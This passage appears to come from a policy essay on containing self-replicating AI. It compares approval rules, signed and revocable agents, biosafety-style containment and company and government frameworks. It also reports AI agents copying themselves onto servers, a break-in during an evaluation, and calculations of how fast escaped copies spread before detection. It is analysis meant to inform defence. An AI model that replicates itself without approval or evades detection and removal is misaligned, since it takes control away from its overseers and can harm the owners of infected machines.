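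A rule that no running copy may start another without outside approval would still allow backups and cloud scaling. Backup software makes copies that sit on a disk without running. When a shop's website gets busy, separate control software starts more web servers, but the web servers don't start any themselves, so each server's own R is zero however many there are.

Requiring human approval would be more of a nuisance with AI agents that divide a large job among helpers, since approving each helper would use up much of the time saved. The operator could instead approve a budget in advance, such as 50 helpers for one hour on the company's own machines.

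Müller and colleagues want complete control over AI reproduction because, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think partial control favours the systems best at escaping. The calculation above supports that reasoning, but not the conclusion that control must be complete. Imperfect removal failed when copies survived for 1.5 days but worked when they survived for one day. Defenders need enough margin to absorb the improvements they expect in the software's ability to escape, which is difficult but much less demanding than perfect control over every copy of every model.

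### Tracking and signing variants

The proposal would also treat variants of AI models like genetic material. Developers would record and review the origin of adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and merges (combinations of several models' weights).

Rana and Singh would extend these lineage records to an agent's instructions, memory, tools and settings. This is sensible because agents with identical weights can behave very differently if their prompts differ. But records made at release can soon go out of date. In Continual Harness, a system Rana and Singh cite, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run.

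After an accident, records would help investigators find other systems that inherited the same fault, much as a carmaker traces every car with a defective brake. They would also help researchers find out whether some variants leave more descendants. However, records don't stop software from spreading, and the shrinking documentation on Hugging Face suggests that voluntary records would be poor.

Requiring agents to be "signed and revocable", as Rana and Singh demand, would be a more powerful check. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching the file if even one bit of the file changes. A computer that runs only signed agents would not run any of the three altered copies in the calculation. If an approved agent turned out to be dangerous, its developer could revoke the signature, and every computer that checks signatures would stop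 running it.

Signatures protect only the computers that check them, and attackers can steal keys, as the Shai-Hulud worms did. An agent's memory is even harder to protect this way. It has to change for the agent to learn, so signing it once isn't enough.

The same proposal would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computers on their own or deploying themselves unsupervised. Agents would have to run in isolated environments and pass shutdown tests that their developers specified in advance, and an independent system would log their riskiest actions. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are simple prohibitions. Prohibitions are easier to audit because an inspector can check whether an agent has a cloud account without estimating how dangerous the agent is.

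### Ulrich's four instruments

Ulrich proposes thresholds for replication rates based on R₀, the value of R at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune. This is practical inside one company's cloud, where the company can use logs to trace which copy started which. It is much harder on the open internet, where the researchers who took over PlugX's server could not even count the infected computers reliably. R also depends on the number of vulnerable machines, so a regulator cannot determine it from a program's code before release. A limit of 1 would also leave no margin for improved copies.

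He also proposes a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code. Software companies already publish warnings about flaws in ordinary programs, which help defenders who act quickly. But the worm that Guan and colleagues built could read such warnings too. Defenders can also fail to use what they know: npm's scanners missed malicious code that had been analysed months earlier. A registry would help mainly if computers applied its warnings automatically.

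Ulrich's "digital biosafety levels" would copy biologists' system, in which harmless bacteria need few precautions and the deadliest viruses need sealed laboratories. Programs that can run only in a simulated computer, like those in Tierra, would need little containment, while an agent that can break into computers would have to run on machines with no route to the internet. This seems the most promising of his ideas, because the burden would fall on the fairly small number of laboratories that do the riskiest work. It also addresses the failure in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

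The last instrument is the regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies test new products under supervision and adjusts the rules as it learns. A sandbox could show which safeguards are tolerable in practice, but it would do nothing about people who never apply to join.

### What AI companies have promised

Leading AI companies publish policies listing the abilities they consider dangerous enough to require extra protection, but self-replication plays a surprisingly small role in them.

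The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. The last is the closest to self-replication and covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Copies running without permission on an AI company's own computers might fall under it, but a small open-weight model spreading between TV boxes probably would not.

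Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, which would help it find unauthorised copies. But the policy is voluntary, and its more ambitious measures are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy also changes often, and the July version was the fifth since February.

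OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category, meaning that OpenAI thought it could pose a risk of severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria for the categories it formally tracks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that defending only against threats one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially for autonomous replication. The objection has become stronger since May 2026, when Air and colleagues demonstrated the steps in detail.

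OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. None of them names self-replication, though the top tier includes a similar example, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". That tier is for models that outperform the best human experts at most complex projects, and the models that copied themselves in the May tests were far weaker.

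Google's original Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. Google dropped that threshold in the February 2025 revision and instead added an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

The clearest rule comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese state-backed laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists self-replication as one of seven risks, with a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. If a model crosses the red line, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. When the laboratory tested 18 models in mid-2025, several reasoning models were in the yellow zone for self-replication and none was in the red.

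Some of Alibaba's Qwen models fit the laboratory's description of self-replication in the 2026 tests. It is less clear whether they would count as red, because that also depends on who is using a model and where. In any case, the laboratory's framework does not bind Alibaba.

Even a clear threshold is weak if the company that set it also decides whether a model has crossed it. After the Hugging Face attack, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have passed one of the company's own red lines. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

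### Laws and international statements

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions the risk of models "self-replicating" only in a recital, a passage that explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. The binding part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework, written partly to comply, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The NotPetya malware would easily have met the financial threshold. An agent that had quietly copied itself onto a thousand servers might not meet it, although that would be the best time to remove the agent.

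Two international statements from 2024 also address self-replicating AI, but neither is legally binding. At a summit in Seoul in May, 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from AI that evades human oversight, including by replicating without explicit human approval, but they did not forbid such AI. In March, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao had met in Beijing and went further, proposing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

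Ordinary criminal law already covers many of the worst cases. A US court convicted Robert Morris of a felony for his 1988 worm, and someone who deliberately releases an AI worm today could face similar charges. Such laws can deter people whom the police can identify and arrest, but they are much less useful against a foreign military or an accidental release.

### Models that people have already downloaded

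Pre-release safeguards come too late for an open-weight model that thousands of people already have. Its developer cannot recall the copies, add a kill switch to them or make their owners keep lineage records. Governments could limit how capable freely available models become by restricting future releases. But this would also end much of the useful adaptation on Hugging Face, and would work poorly unless all the main AI-producing countries took part.

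The remaining defences apply to computers rather than models. They include the identity checks that AI systems struggled to pass in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and searches for unexpected transfers of model weights. Both can work even if the attacker has broken rules about AI.

Household devices are harder to protect, because an infected TV box may still play films, so its owner has little reason to clean it. Manufacturers are in a better position to act. Since April 2024, Britain has banned the sale of connected consumer devices with easily guessed default passwords. The ban slows the spread of every program that relies on such passwords, though it is not aimed at AI.

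Making targets scarce may matter more than removing copies quickly. In the May 2026 demonstration, each new copy took about 54 minutes, and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. With an endless supply of easy targets, one copy could make about 270 others in those ten days. Even if companies detected intruders within a day, it could still make about 27. But if a copy needed a month to find a suitable server it could break into, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, would be only about a third, even at today's detection speed.
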